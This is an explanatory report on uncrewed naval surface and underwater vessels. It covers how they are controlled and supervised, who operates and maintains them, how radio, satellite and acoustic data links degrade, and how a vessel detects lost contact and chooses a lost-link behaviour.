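# Crew Training and Data-Link Reliability in Naval Autonomy

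## Uncrewed naval vessels, the people who supervise them and the links between them

An uncrewed surface vessel (USV) is a boat or ship with no one aboard, steered by onboard software, a remote operator or both. An uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV) operates below the surface and spends most of its time out of radio contact. Navies use both to watch stretches of sea, hunt for mines, carry sensors or weapons, and enter waters where a commander would rather not send sailors. People still run the missions from shore or from another ship. They set the task, follow the vessel's progress, step in when something goes wrong and repair the machinery afterwards. A data link is the radio, satellite or acoustic connection that carries the vessel's reports to these people and their commands to the vessel.

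A mission can fail because the link slows down or drops out, or because a person misreads a screen or sends the wrong order. It can also fail because the software mistakes a buoy for a boat or a fuel pump seizes. How much the result depends on a reliable link and a well-trained crew, and how much on the software and machinery, probably varies with the kind of mission. This balance affects where a navy should spend its money and its sailors' time.

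### One contact on a patrol

Suppose a USV of about a hundred tons is patrolling twenty miles ahead of a group of warships. Before dawn, its radar detects a small object moving slowly across its path. Onboard software compares the radar return with camera images and any identity signal the object is broadcasting, and classifies it as a fishing boat with low confidence. The vessel sends a report across the link with the object's position, course and likely identity, and perhaps a still picture. An operator on a destroyer reads the report, studies any picture and decides to take a closer look. The operator sends a command to approach to within a mile, and the vessel turns when it receives it.

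This chain crosses the link twice, and a break has different effects in each direction. If the report never arrives, the operator does not know there is a decision to make. If the command never arrives, the operator may go on believing that the vessel has turned. Delay also matters, because a boat making ten knots covers about 300 metres a minute and the operator's picture of it is always somewhat old. If the radar misses the boat, there is no report to send, however good the communications are.

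The US Navy designed a system around such a chain more than two decades ago. The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) describes the Remote Minehunting System, a 21-foot diesel craft that ran almost submerged. A destroyer was to launch the craft and hold back while it towed sensors through the suspect area on a preprogrammed route. The craft's processors detected and located "minelike" objects. It then radioed the images and positions to the destroyer, where further processing determined whether each object was a mine. An operator could start this processing, or the ship's system could run it automatically.

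Task Force 59, the US unit that has operated drones in the Middle East since 2021, has a looser version of the same arrangement. According to ABC News' *What to know about the unmanned drone boat* (2026), software looks for patterns of behaviour in the drones' sensor data, and the results go to commanders and ships in the region.

### Three ways of controlling a vessel

The operator in the example set a goal and left the steering to the software. This is supervisory control, in which software runs the vessel while a person sets goals, watches and intervenes. If fishing nets had lain across the route, the operator might have switched to teleoperation, steering the vessel continuously from the destroyer. If the link had gone down just after the report, the vessel would have been operating without contact, relying only on its software and its last orders.

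The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, distinguishes remote, semi-autonomous and autonomous operation. The term "autonomous" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify whether anyone can reach the vessel. Software can steer a vessel while a supervisor watches it over a perfect link.

A single vessel can pass through all three conditions in a day. It might leave a crowded harbour under teleoperation and switch to supervisory control in open water. In the evening the group's commander might order radio silence, since transmissions reveal a ship's position, and the vessel would operate alone until morning. Loss of contact can therefore be deliberate. When the Navy invited designs for a new class of USV in July 2025, it asked for vessels that could avoid collisions even when they had to stop radio and radar transmissions.

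Seahawk, a medium USV that Leidos built for the US Navy, has worked in more than one of these ways. A photograph in *Theodore Roosevelt Carrier Strike Group Trains with Unmanned Surface Vessel* (Plummer, 2026) shows a petty officer running it through a "local teleoperated control system" in the Pacific that April. Leidos (2026) lists autonomous navigation, collision avoidance and remote control over alternative communications paths among its capabilities. Its older sister ship, Sea Hunter, took part in the RIMPAC exercise in 2026 and covered more than 2,000 nautical miles from Pearl Harbor to San Diego autonomously. Leidos, which makes the software, does not report how often anyone intervened on that voyage or how much of it the vessel spent in contact, so the distance is better evidence of the vessel's endurance than of its independence from operators.

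The demands on the link and the crew depend on how the vessel is controlled. Teleoperation needs a fast, unbroken connection and someone who can handle a ship through a camera. Under supervisory control, a gap of a few seconds may do no harm, but the supervisor has to notice a rare software error during a long watch. When the vessel is out of contact, the crew cannot intervene, and their skill matters only in the limits they set and the engine checks they made beforehand. UUVs usually operate this way. In 2005 the National Research Council suggested more autonomy as one way around the difficulty of communicating under water, because it reduces the need to communicate.

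### Who does the work

An operator watches and commands the vessel. A maintainer keeps its engines, sensors and radios working. A mission commander decides what the vessel does and where it may go, and is responsible for the outcome. An engineer from the company that made the vessel or its software helps when the vessel behaves in a way the sailors cannot explain.

In the US Navy, one sailor may both operate and maintain an uncrewed vessel. Keenan (2026) reports in *USVDIV-32 Advances Unmanned Operations With NATO During BALTOPS 2026* that Robotics Warfare Specialists, an enlisted occupation created in 2024, train to do both on craft such as the 16-foot Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC). Nobody is aboard to clear a blocked filter, so nearly all maintenance happens before departure or after return. The Congressional Research Service notes that US law now reflects this by requiring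 contracts for medium and large USVs to include a demonstration in which the propulsion and electrical systems run for 720 continuous hours, or thirty days, without maintenance or repair.

Lieutenants command the Navy's newest small-boat divisions, according to Alfaro's *Commanders of Unmanned Surface Vessel Divisions 31,32,33 Assume Command* (2026). The chain of command is less clear when an uncrewed surface vessel sails with a larger force. A division's sailors may be at the controls while the group's commander decides where the ships go, and someone has to settle whose order the vessel follows. In February 2026 Admiral Daryl Caudle, the chief of naval operations, was not ready to release a strategy for uncrewed systems because the Navy was still working out the command structure, according to Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship*. Caudle has raised the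 idea of one commander for all robotic systems, who could coordinate work above and below the surface. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, thought such a commander might be a useful advocate, but warned that another command would require more coordination and add risk. He said it may be better to leave the vessels with the existing communities so that each one learns to use them.

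Operators may need help from the software's engineers, whose role is easy to overlook. Leidos software runs both Seahawk and Sea Hunter, and if either vessel makes a turn that its operator cannot explain, the cause may lie in code that Leidos staff know best. In its 2025 invitation, the Navy asked for documented interfaces and an open software architecture so that other firms could add or replace parts. That would reduce the dependence on Leidos, but it would not put an engineer aboard the destroyer to help when a problem arises at night.

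### What it means to perform as intended

For a navy, a vessel performs as intended only when it does its task, keeps itself and bystanders safe, and stays within its orders. If the USV in the example identifies the fishing boat but cuts across its bow, it has failed on safety. If it identifies the boat safely but follows it into waters that the commander had closed to the USV, it has exceeded its orders.

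The closest thing to an official American standard is the list of desired attributes that accompanied the Navy's 2025 invitation, which the Congressional Research Service reprints. The Navy wanted vessels that follow the international collision regulations (COLREGs), can be controlled from a station ashore or on another ship, and can safely continue the mission after losing contact with that station. None of these attributes was mandatory. In March 2026 the Navy replaced the programme with a marketplace for production-ready designs, Breaking Defense reported.

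A vessel that continues its mission after losing contact may complete the task, but its orders are only as current as the last message it received. A mission that made sense at noon may no longer make sense at six if a ceasefire has been declared in between. A vessel that stops and waits is less likely to exceed its orders but more likely to leave the task undone, and it may not be safe if it stops in a shipping lane.

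### The fleet in late 2026

American crews have practised mostly on small boats. The U.S. Navy set up Unmanned Surface Vessel Squadron 3 in May 2024 to run a fleet of GARCs. Squadron 7, a second small-boat squadron, followed in April 2025, and its first commander called sailors "our center of gravity" (Millar, 2026, *Unmanned Surface Vessel Squadron 7 Established!*). Squadron 3 gained Divisions 31, 32 and 33 in January 2026. Division 32 took GARCs to that year's BALTOPS exercise in the Baltic, where the boats played the attackers while allied crews practised spotting them and judging whether they were approaching.

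Task Force 59 has used a somewhat larger boat, the Corsair, since late March 2026. It is 24 feet long and can carry 1,000 pounds over 1,000 nautical miles, according to figures from its maker, Saronic, in MarineLink's *US Navy Drone Rescues Apache Helicopter Crew* (2026). TWZ's *This Is The Corsair Drone Boat That Plucked The Downed Apache Crew* reports that the Navy's agreement with Saronic is worth $392 million.

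Squadron 1 is responsible for the medium USVs, and the U.S. Navy describes its mission as leading their introduction and deployment. Sailors of its Division 13 operate Seahawk, a three-hulled composite vessel that displaces 145 long tons at full load and carries 14,000 gallons of fuel, according to Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (2026). The Navy sent four uncrewed ships to the western Pacific in 2023, but Martin regarded everything up to 2026 as testing. In October 2026, the Navy deployed a medium USV for the first time with a carrier strike group, the force of warships that sails with an aircraft carrier.

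Hung Cao, the acting Navy secretary, announced on 8 October that the USS Theodore Roosevelt's strike group had deployed with an uncrewed vessel (Vincent, 2026, *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*). Navy spokespeople would not name the vessel. It is very probably Seahawk, because Caudle said in April that Seahawk would deploy with the Roosevelt, and Leidos placed it with the group on 8 September. Vincent and Naval Today report that the carrier left California in late September, whereas The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (2026) reports that it left San Diego on 8 October. Cao invited the audience to imagine "more guns out there", but Seahawk was unarmed when Leidos delivered it in 2021, and the Navy has not disclosed what it carries now.

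Much of the deployment's value lies in what the Navy may learn from it. Before the group sailed, Martin told Breaking Defense that the Navy would want to know how easily and reliably it could communicate with Seahawk, and whether to keep the vessel close or over the horizon. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, pointed out that Seahawk is slower than the carrier and could fall behind on a fast transit. Fuel is another concern, and the destroyer USS Chafee had practised refuelling Seahawk at sea.

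More medium USVs may follow soon. The Navy picked seven designs for prototype testing in May 2026 and hopes to have vessels to lease or buy in fiscal year 2027, but its record gives some reason to doubt the timetable. The US government's auditors, GAO, found in *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) that several decades of naval research into such systems had only limited success in turning them into acquisition programmes. Navy officials also told the auditors that a lack of formal responsibilities was still causing confusion.

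American uncrewed underwater vehicles (UUVs) cleared mines from the Strait of Hormuz during the 2026 conflict with Iran. Cao said nothing else could have done the job in a contested area. UUVs had also cleared mines at the Iraqi port of Umm Qasr in 2003 (Lyons-Burt, 2026, *Top 5 UUV and USV Use Cases at the Navy*). The Razorback, a current UUV that sailors launch from the shore or a ship's deck, has deployed with the fleet since fiscal year 2021, according to The Cipher Brief. Defense Daily's *Spending Plan Outlines How Navy Seeks To Expand UUV Production* reported that the Pentagon plans to expand UUV production while moving away from the extra-large Orca.

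Ukraine has relied on USVs far more heavily in war. Its attacks forced Russia to withdraw most of its naval forces from occupied Crimea (Altman, 2026, *Navy's Top Admiral Says Getting Drone Boats To The Fight*). Nearly all of that fighting took place in the Black Sea, where Ukraine still holds more than a hundred miles of shoreline. In November 2026, Ukrainian USVs attacked Russian ships in and near Benghazi, Libya. The USVs supposedly came from a mothership, though Russia says they were launched from Albania, which Albania denies. Caudle has cautioned against applying Ukraine's lessons directly to a navy that has to deliver its boats across an ocean and sustain them there. Distance also affects the link, because a boat in mid-Pacific is out of reach of the shore stations that a boat near a friendly coast can use.

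### Two rescues near Hormuz

On 9 June 2026 a US Army Apache helicopter came down in the sea off Oman. A Corsair found the two crew members, who climbed aboard, and carried them to a place where a helicopter hoisted them up. The rescue took about two hours. On 4 December a Corsair also helped to recover a pilot from an F-16 that went down over the Strait of Hormuz, according to AP's *F-16 fighter jet goes down over the Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

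Both missions evidently did what the Navy wanted, but it is much harder to work out why. A military spokesman said in June that commanders had chosen the boat for its proximity and capability. The official statements that ABC News quoted did not cover who or what was steering, or how well the link held. Training and communications mattered a great deal if a practised operator brought the boat alongside two people in the water over a clean video feed, but they may have mattered rather little if software ran the search and the approach. Because a success is compatible with either account, telling them apart requires cases in which one part of the chain failed while the rest kept working.

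## How radio, satellite and underwater links degrade

Most links get worse before they break, so an operator who has lost a USV's video can often still order it to stop. As a link degrades, it carries less data, messages take longer to arrive (latency), the delay varies more from one message to the next (jitter), and some messages never arrive (packet loss). Packets are the small blocks, usually no more than 1,500 bytes each, into which a network divides the data it carries. How quickly a link degrades depends largely on whether it uses direct radio, a satellite or sound in water.

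### Radio between two antennas

Radio at the frequencies that carry a lot of data travels in nearly straight lines, so the two antennas need a clear line of sight. The range between small craft and the shore is a few miles, or about twenty with tall masts. The signal crosses seven miles in less than 40 microseconds, so almost all the latency comes from the radios and computers at either end.

In *Assessing Communications Equipment Performance for Reliable USV Teleoperation and Autonomy*, Saglam, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) at Old Dominion University in Virginia measured a link over open water between two MPU5 radios, a model in common use on military uncrewed craft. They set up one radio on the shore at Norfolk with a directional antenna and put the other on a vessel, which stopped at 14 points between 0.1 and 7 miles out. At each point they ran two test programs at six data rates each,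 for a total of 168 runs. One program, written by the team, sent data at fixed rates from 5 to 1,500 kilobytes a second and counted lost packets. The other, a standard tool called iPerf3, first sent data as fast as it could to find the link's maximum rate, then repeated the test at 90% of that maximum and at four lower rates.

The maximum rate fell in steps as the vessel moved out, while jitter hardly changed until the last point:

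| Distance (miles) | Maximum data rate (Mbit/s) | Jitter at that rate (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1.6 | 45–48 | under 0.6 |
| about 2 | about 31 | under 0.6 |
| 3 to 6 | 18–22 | mostly 0.5–0.8 |
| 7 | 2.29 (capped by the testers) | 7.2 |

At seven miles, the test without a rate cap hung for more than a minute or lost the connection. The team therefore capped the rate at 2.29 Mbit/s, the highest that held steady, but the link still lost about 4.6% of packets.

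Loss was much lower for light traffic. At rates from 5 to 100 kilobytes a second, which cover typical commands and status reports, it stayed at about 0.002% at every distance. At 500 kilobytes a second, it approached 4.7% at seven miles, when a large cargo ship briefly blocked the path. Loss did not rise smoothly with distance, and a ship blocking the path could increase it more than an extra mile of range.

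The seven-mile figures are less certain than they look because the two tests gave inconsistent results. The team's own program got about 95% of its packets through at 500 kilobytes a second (4 Mbit/s), nearly twice the rate that iPerf3 could sustain from the same spot. The programs ran one after the other, so the link may have changed in between.

Saglam and colleagues also report packet losses of 92–97% at most distances in their uncapped runs, which do not represent normal use. In these runs, iPerf3 sent packets as fast as the computer could produce them, with no feedback to slow it down. The radio could transmit only a small part of this traffic and dropped the rest. If 20 Mbit/s arrived while 95% of packets were lost, the laptop must have been sending about 400 Mbit/s. When the team kept the rate below the link's capacity, the losses almost disappeared.

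The trial took place in favourable conditions. Winds were below five knots, the sea was nearly flat, the vessel stayed still during each test, and the two radios faced no interference. The 168 runs lasted 20 seconds each, a total of 56 minutes of transmission, which is too little to catch a fault that occurs once a day. Both programs sent data from shore to vessel, the direction in which commands travel, whereas video goes the other way. The team set out to evaluate latency, but the paper gives no figures for it. The results are good evidence of how the radios perform in calm weather, but little evidence of how they would perform on a boat pitching in a two-metre sea.

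### Where the horizon cuts the link

The link may have faltered at seven miles because the Earth got in the way. A straight line from an antenna of height h just touches the sea at a distance of √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius. With a radius of 6,371 km and heights in metres, the greatest distance at which two antennas can "see" each other is:

distance in km = 3.57 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

Saglam and colleagues did not publish this calculation for their own trial, but they reported the antenna heights. The centre of the shore antenna was 2.81 metres above the water, and the base of the vessel's antenna was 2.40 metres above it. With these heights, the formula gives about 11.5 km (7.2 statute miles), just beyond the distance at which the link failed to carry full traffic.

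The match is suggestive, but a little too neat. Air normally bends radio waves slightly downward, and engineers allow for this by using 4.12 instead of 3.57, which moves the horizon out to about 8.3 miles. A signal also weakens before it reaches the horizon. Radio waves spread out around the straight line between the antennas, and the sea starts to obstruct them well before it blocks that line. The sea also reflects part of the signal, and with antennas this low the reflection largely cancels the direct wave. Beyond the first few hundred metres, doubling the distance cuts the received power to roughly a sixteenth. Both effects would have weakened the link at seven miles, and higher antennas would have reduced them.

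Suppose the destroyer in the earlier patrol example has its antenna at 25 metres and the USV has one at 10. With the allowance for refraction, the same formula gives a horizon of about 21 miles, so a USV patrolling 20 miles ahead would be at the edge of direct radio contact. A few miles farther out, the two would need a satellite or another relay.

Land and the vessel's own movement can break a radio link even within the horizon. Villa, Taipalmaa and colleagues (2020), in *aColor*, fitted a USV near Tampere in Finland with a directional Wi-Fi antenna that a motor kept pointed at the control station. The Wi-Fi signal remained acceptable until an island came between the boat and the station. The backup, a mobile-phone connection, stayed stable throughout the route but carried only 100 Mbit/s, compared with 400 for the Wi-Fi. The team also had to stiffen the boat's original mast because it shook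 badly in waves, which was especially harmful for an antenna with a narrow beam. The station ashore aimed its own antenna using position reports that the USV sent over the link, so a break could also cut off the data needed to point the antenna again.

### Why video fails before commands

*System Architecture and Communication Infrastructure for the RoboVaaS project* (Coccolo, Delea and colleagues, 2022) sets out the data rates needed in a port-robotics project. It allows 1 Mbit/s for each video stream, 50 kbit/s for the commands that steer a surface vessel, and 5 kbit/s for commands to a small underwater inspection vehicle. Seven miles off Norfolk, two such video streams would have used 2 of the 2.29 Mbit/s available, and the steering commands about 2% of it. If the capacity had then halved, one video stream would have had to be dropped, but the steering commands would still have fit easily.

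Packet loss also affects video more than control messages. The control messages in the RoboVaaS tests were under 1.2 kilobytes, so each fit in one packet. A video stream of 1 Mbit/s at ten frames a second needs about nine packets per frame. If the link loses 4.7% of packets at random, about 95% of control messages arrive at the first attempt, but only 0.953⁹, or 65%, of frames arrive complete. A lost packet can also damage later frames, because most compressed video encodes each frame as its differences from earlier ones.

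A vessel can also act on a command that arrives late, whereas a frame that arrives two seconds late is of little use for steering. If the control station sends a command three times and each copy has a 4.7% chance of being lost, all three will be lost about once in 10,000 attempts, assuming the losses are independent. But a cargo ship that blocks the path for ten seconds will stop all three copies if they are sent within one second, so spreading the repeats out helps.

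Commands have this advantage only if the network protects it. When video and commands wait in the same queue for an overloaded radio, the radio may discard a stop order along with the video. The control station and the vessel therefore need to send short messages first, or cut the video rate before the queue fills. Saglam and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which software tracks jitter and loss and switches to less frequent updates or lower-quality data as the link weakens. Heartbeats, the small regular messages by which a vessel checks that it is still in contact, may likewise keep arriving long after the operator has lost a usable picture.

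### Links through satellites

A satellite link lets any vessel with a clear view of the sky communicate beyond the horizon, with a delay that depends mainly on the satellite's altitude. A geostationary satellite stays about 36,000 km above one point on the equator. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up and back down, so an operator waits at least half a second to see the result of a command. A satellite in low orbit, some 500 km up, adds only three or four milliseconds to each one-way transmission when it is overhead. But it soon moves out of view, and the terminal has to switch to another.

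Some of the best recent measurements at sea come from two cruise ships. *A First Look at Starlink Maritime on Cruise Ships* (Zhao, Malekinasab and Pan, 2026) reports the performance of Starlink, SpaceX's low-orbit satellite network, measured from a cabin on *Utopia of the Seas* near the Bahamas and another on *Silver Muse* in the Adriatic. The round trip between the ship's terminal and the site where Starlink joins the wider internet took about 20 ms on both voyages. In its busiest minute, one terminal on *Utopia of the Seas* received 162 Mbit/s and sent 71 Mbit/s. These rates reflect how much data passengers were using, so the capacity may have been higher.

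Results from a smaller vessel are similar. In *FjordLink*, Denizer, Dohse and Landsiedel (2025) compared Starlink with 5G, the mobile-phone standard, on a research vessel in coastal waters, with remote steering in mind. They report median round trips under 50 ms and average upload rates above 35 Mbit/s on the two networks. Upload matters more than download for a USV, which has to send video but receives little more than commands. Starlink also did better than 5G on the slowest 1% of messages, which are the most likely to trouble someone steering by camera.

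Zhao and colleagues recorded frequent interruptions, but most lasted a second or less. *Utopia of the Seas* had 44 in 83.5 hours, and *Silver Muse* had 364 in 131.7 hours. Obstructions caused 84 of those on *Silver Muse*, most of them while the ship lay beside a bridge in the port of Dubrovnik. One obstruction there cut off the terminal for about six seconds. It failed to connect to several satellites and recovered only at the next scheduled switch, which Starlink makes every 15 seconds. A destroyer could similarly block part of the sky for a USV refueling alongside it. At sea, a large cruise ship is steadier than a 24-foot boat, so small craft may do worse than these figures suggest.

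Some problems arose after the signal reached the ship. The onboard network added eight or nine milliseconds to the typical round trip, and on *Utopia of the Seas* one message in twenty took 110 ms or more. The researchers' internet address also changed when the ship's router moved them to another terminal or when Starlink connected the ship through a different ground site. Ordinary web browsing copes with this, but a control program that expects a fixed address would have to reconnect, even if the satellite signal never weakened. A navy with a fast satellite service can therefore still have a poor control link if it neglects the network at either end. Separately, wider Starlink failures can cut off many vessels at once.

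In October 2026 the US Navy announced a much longer-range test of satellite control, though with an aircraft. According to Seapower Magazine's *MQ-25A Remotely Controlled By At-Sea Aircraft Carrier Control Station* (2026), a Navy press release, a control station aboard the carrier USS Ronald Reagan in the Pacific connected through low-orbit satellites to an MQ-25A Stingray, an uncrewed refuelling aircraft. The aircraft was more than 2,100 miles away at Boeing's facility in Mascoutah, Illinois. Light travels that far in about 11 ms, so distance alone need not rule out responsive control.

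The demonstration may have been more modest than the headline suggests. Satam (2026), in *MQ-25A Stingray Remotely Controlled from USS Ronald Reagan*, writes that the aircraft took off from Boeing's facility, but the Navy says in its release only that it was "located at" the site. Satam also points out that the Navy gave no date for the test. The Navy also did not report latency, loss or duration, or list the commands that the carrier sent. The test shows that a ship under way can reach and command an aircraft through these satellites, but it does not show how well the connection would hold through a mission.

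The Navy had already used such a link with an aircraft in flight. According to NAVAIR's *US Navy General Atomics and Lockheed Martin Complete Unmanned Aviation Control Station Flight*, Navy pilots in Maryland sent flight commands to an MQ-20 Avenger flying from a test site in California and received data from its mission systems. The control station was on land for that flight, and the new element in October was putting it on a moving ship.

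### Sound under water

Seawater absorbs radio so strongly that a submerged UUV can use it only over very short distances. Light can carry data quickly through clear water, but murky water scatters it, and the transmitter and receiver have to stay aligned. Over much longer distances, a UUV has to send its messages as sound.

Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres a second, roughly 200,000 times slower than radio through air, so an acoustic signal takes about 6.7 seconds to cover 10 km. At that distance, an operator waits more than 13 seconds for confirmation of a command, even if the vehicle replies at once, and better equipment cannot shorten that delay.

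Underwater acoustic links with higher data rates also have shorter ranges, because water absorbs high-frequency sound faster than low-frequency sound. The survey *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) gives typical figures for three frequency bands. Frequencies of 1–10 kHz can reach tens or hundreds of kilometres but carry only tens to hundreds of bits a second. Between 10 and 100 kHz, the range falls to a few kilometres and the rate rises to kilobits a second. Above 100 kHz, a link can carry hundreds of kilobits a second, but over a few hundred metres at most.

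Equipment that researchers have put in the water is often slower still. *An Asynchronous Triggered MAC Protocol for Underwater Acoustic Networks* (2026) describes a modem that sends 1,000 bits a second, in packets of up to 200 bytes, with a stable range of 5.5 km. After a 0.3-second opening signal, a full packet takes 1.6 seconds to send and another 3.7 seconds to cross that distance. The modems in *Is DRL-based MAC Ready for Underwater Acoustic Networks?* (2026) ran at 100 bits a second and needed about five seconds between transmissions. None of these modems could carry live video, since one second of the RoboVaaS video would take nearly 17 minutes to send even at 1,000 bits a second.

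A modem's rated range may also be a poor guide to its range in a particular stretch of sea. *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Cosimo, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of acoustic modems on two UUVs off La Spezia, Italy, on 19 November 2025, in water about 108 metres deep. One vehicle sent the other 100 packets of 64 bytes each over eight and a half minutes. The leading vehicle then measured the speed of sound at different depths to find where it was lowest, because sound tends to bend back towards that depth and so travels farther along it. It sent the other vehicle a command to move to that depth, and the test began again.

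| Distance at start (metres) | Packets received at first depths | Packets received at chosen depth |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 98 | 59 |
| 265 | 78 | 35 |
| 960 | 9 | 15 |
| 1,030 | 15 | 17 |

At about a kilometre, the vehicles lost at least 83 of every 100 packets whichever depth they used. Cosimo and colleagues conclude that changing depth helped at this range and made a negligible difference at shorter ranges. Their counts don't support the second conclusion, since reception fell by 39 and 43 packets in the two shorter-range tests. The gains at the longer range were two and six packets, each in a single test, and could easily be chance. In the team's simulation, by contrast, almost every packet arrived at 500 metres even without a change of depth.

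The researchers name some causes that the simulation may have missed. The vehicles drifted after they dived, and nobody could measure the true distance between them. The modems also received the strongest signal when the vehicles were stern to stern and the weakest when they were bow to bow, so an operator may lose contact with a UUV simply because it has turned round. More generally, sound bends as temperature and pressure change with depth, which can leave zones of near silence, and echoes from the surface and seabed interfere with the direct signal.

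### A surface vessel as a relay

Radio works badly in water and sound barely crosses into air, so a craft at the surface can relay messages between an underwater vehicle and its operator. A USV that follows a UUV receives its messages through an acoustic modem below the hull, stores them and sends them on by radio or satellite. Commands take the same route in reverse. If the USV stays within 1.5 km of the UUV, sound takes at most a second to pass between them, and a satellite link can carry the message the rest of the way to the operator in a fraction of a second.

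Such relays already exist on a small scale. In the RoboVaaS project, a surface vessel collected readings from underwater sensors by acoustic modem and sent them to a server ashore by radio. The American shipbuilder HII has tried this with naval craft. NextGenDefense reports that HII's ROMULUS 7 USV served as a surface gateway for a REMUS UUV and carried acoustic links, Wi-Fi, Starlink and mesh radios, which pass messages from one radio to the next. HII called the demonstration a success, but the account includes no data rates, distances or losses.

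A USV relay shortens the slow underwater link but does not make the modem faster. A UUV with a 1,000-bit-per-second modem can still send only short reports, and a USV with an excellent satellite link cannot forward a packet it did not receive. The USV can request the packet again, which is quicker from nearby than from 10 km away. However, the navy has to keep a second craft in position, and the USV may reveal roughly where the UUV is working.

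A relay's above-water link can also limit the mission. At La Spezia, an operator on the support ship followed the two UUVs through a buoy that had an acoustic modem below the water and a Wi-Fi link above it. The Wi-Fi's range helped determine how far from the ship the researchers could run their tests.

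## How a vessel detects lost contact and what it does next

A vessel can detect a broken link only by the absence of incoming messages. For the first few seconds, a permanent failure looks the same as a brief one, so the vessel's designers have to decide how long a silence must last before the software treats contact as lost. They also have to decide what the vessel does next, when nobody can correct it.

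### Counting missed heartbeats

Suppose the control station sends a heartbeat message every second. A counter on the vessel goes up by one each second that no heartbeat arrives and resets to zero when one does. When the counter reaches a set threshold, the vessel treats contact as lost and begins its lost-link behaviour. Saglam and colleagues call this a "virtual tether".

Jitter, or variation in delay, can cause misses because a heartbeat that arrives after its one-second interval has ended counts as missed even though the link delivered it. Designers can allow for this by adding a small margin to each interval. A steady delay, such as that of a geostationary satellite link, does not cause misses because the heartbeats still arrive one second apart.

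Heartbeats from the station show only that messages are reaching the vessel. If the return path fails, they keep arriving, and the vessel continues operating even though the operator no longer receives its messages. To detect this, the vessel can send its own heartbeats, and each end can report the last one it received. This exchange shows only that the two computers are in contact, which may be true even when the operator has left the room.

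The threshold is a compromise. If it is too low, a few lost packets will make the vessel abandon its task while the link still works. If it is too high, the vessel will continue on old orders after a real break. Take a USV moving at 35 knots, or 18 metres a second, over a link that loses 5% of heartbeats, with each loss independent of the others. For a loss probability p and a threshold of n misses, the average time to the first false alarm is:

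time in seconds = (1 − pⁿ) / (pⁿ × (1 − p))

With a threshold of three misses, a false alarm occurs about every 2.3 hours, and the vessel travels up to 54 metres before it detects a real break. With a threshold of five, the figures are 39 days and 90 metres. Each extra miss makes false alarms about 20 times rarer and adds only 18 metres to the distance travelled, so five looks like the better threshold.

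Saglam and colleagues measured a loss rate of about 0.002% for light traffic. At that rate, the formula gives one false alarm in 79 years, even with a threshold of two. The team concludes in one passage that designers can safely use "aggressive" timeouts and in another that they can use "conservative" ones, but recommends no value in seconds. An average loss rate is not enough to set a timeout, because the right value depends on how long the gaps last. The team's 20-second runs were too short to measure a 30-second gap.

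### Losses that come in bursts

The formula treats heartbeat losses as independent, but a passing cargo ship or the vessel's own mast can block the signal for several seconds. After one missed heartbeat, the next will probably be missed too.

Suppose the link still loses 5% of heartbeats, but all the losses come in ten-second blackouts, one every 200 seconds:

| Misses before alarm | Greatest distance before detection | Time between false alarms, independent losses | Time between false alarms, ten-second blackouts |
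|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 m | 7 minutes | 3 min 20 s |
| 3 | 54 m | 2.3 hours | 3 min 20 s |
| 5 | 90 m | 39 days | 3 min 20 s |
| 11 | 198 m | about 7 million years | no false alarms |

Raising the threshold from three misses to five now prevents no false alarms, because every blackout outlasts both. Only a threshold longer than the blackout helps. Real blackouts also vary in length. If a blackout has a 90% chance each second of continuing for another second, the average length is still ten seconds, but even a threshold of 20 misses produces a false alarm about every 25 minutes. The six-second Starlink interruption beside the bridge in Dubrovnik would have exceeded a five-miss threshold.

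To set a threshold well, designers need a record of how long gaps last in the waters where the vessel will work. They can also make the response gradual. A USV might slow to five knots after three misses and begin its full lost-link behaviour only after 20. Once it had slowed, it would cover about 44 metres in the remaining 17 seconds, compared with 306 metres at 35 knots. A short blackout would then delay the vessel slightly without ending its mission.

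### Choosing a lost-link behaviour

The simplest response is to stop the engines and drift. This is right when the propellers are the main danger, such as when contact fails while people are climbing aboard from the water. Drifting is dangerous near land because a one-knot current carries a boat almost two kilometres in an hour.

A vessel that has lost contact can use its engines to hold its position. It stays where the crew last saw it, which suits a short outage in open water, but it becomes an obstacle in a shipping lane and an easy target within range of an enemy. Holding position usually depends on satellite navigation, and an enemy who has jammed the link may have jammed that too.

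Returning makes most sense when the vessel's own movement broke the link. A USV that has just passed behind an island can retrace its track for a mile and will probably regain contact. Heading straight home is riskier, because the direct route may cross a sandbank or a minefield, and an enemy could follow the USV to the ship that launched it. A shared return point adds a risk of collision. If the two dozen boats that lost contact in August 2025 had all headed for the same place, they would have had to avoid one another without supervision.

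A UUV surveying the seabed normally continues its mission after losing contact, and continuing also suits a USV on a long ocean passage. However, the vessel's orders can go out of date. If a friendly minehunter moves into a USV's patrol area an hour after the link fails, nobody can warn the USV, which may treat the minehunter as a suspicious contact.

The vessel can also continue with fewer permissions. In the earlier patrol example, the USV might keep the fishing boat in view from two miles away and store its pictures, but lose permission to approach. An undated article from the Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy, supports this option and notes that other writers want machines to carry encoded boundaries and abort rules for periods without contact. Removing a permission is dangerous if the vessel needs it for its own safety. For example, a USV that may not leave its patrol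 area while out of contact cannot move out of a storm's path.

The right response to lost contact can change several times in one voyage, so the crew has to update the setting as the vessel moves from harbour to coast to open sea. If they forget, a USV may stop in a shipping lane because it still has the setting that was correct at the pier.

All these behaviours need a working computer on board, and a computer failure may be why contact was lost. In *Navigating the Uncharted Waters*, Arnaoot (2025) proposes a second, simpler controller that watches the main one. If the main controller stops sending data or issues dangerous commands, the second controller cuts the main one's power, takes the boat to the nearest safe pickup point and informs the control station. The proposal has no trial results, but it covers a failure that a heartbeat counter running on the main computer would miss.

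### The compromise on Bauza

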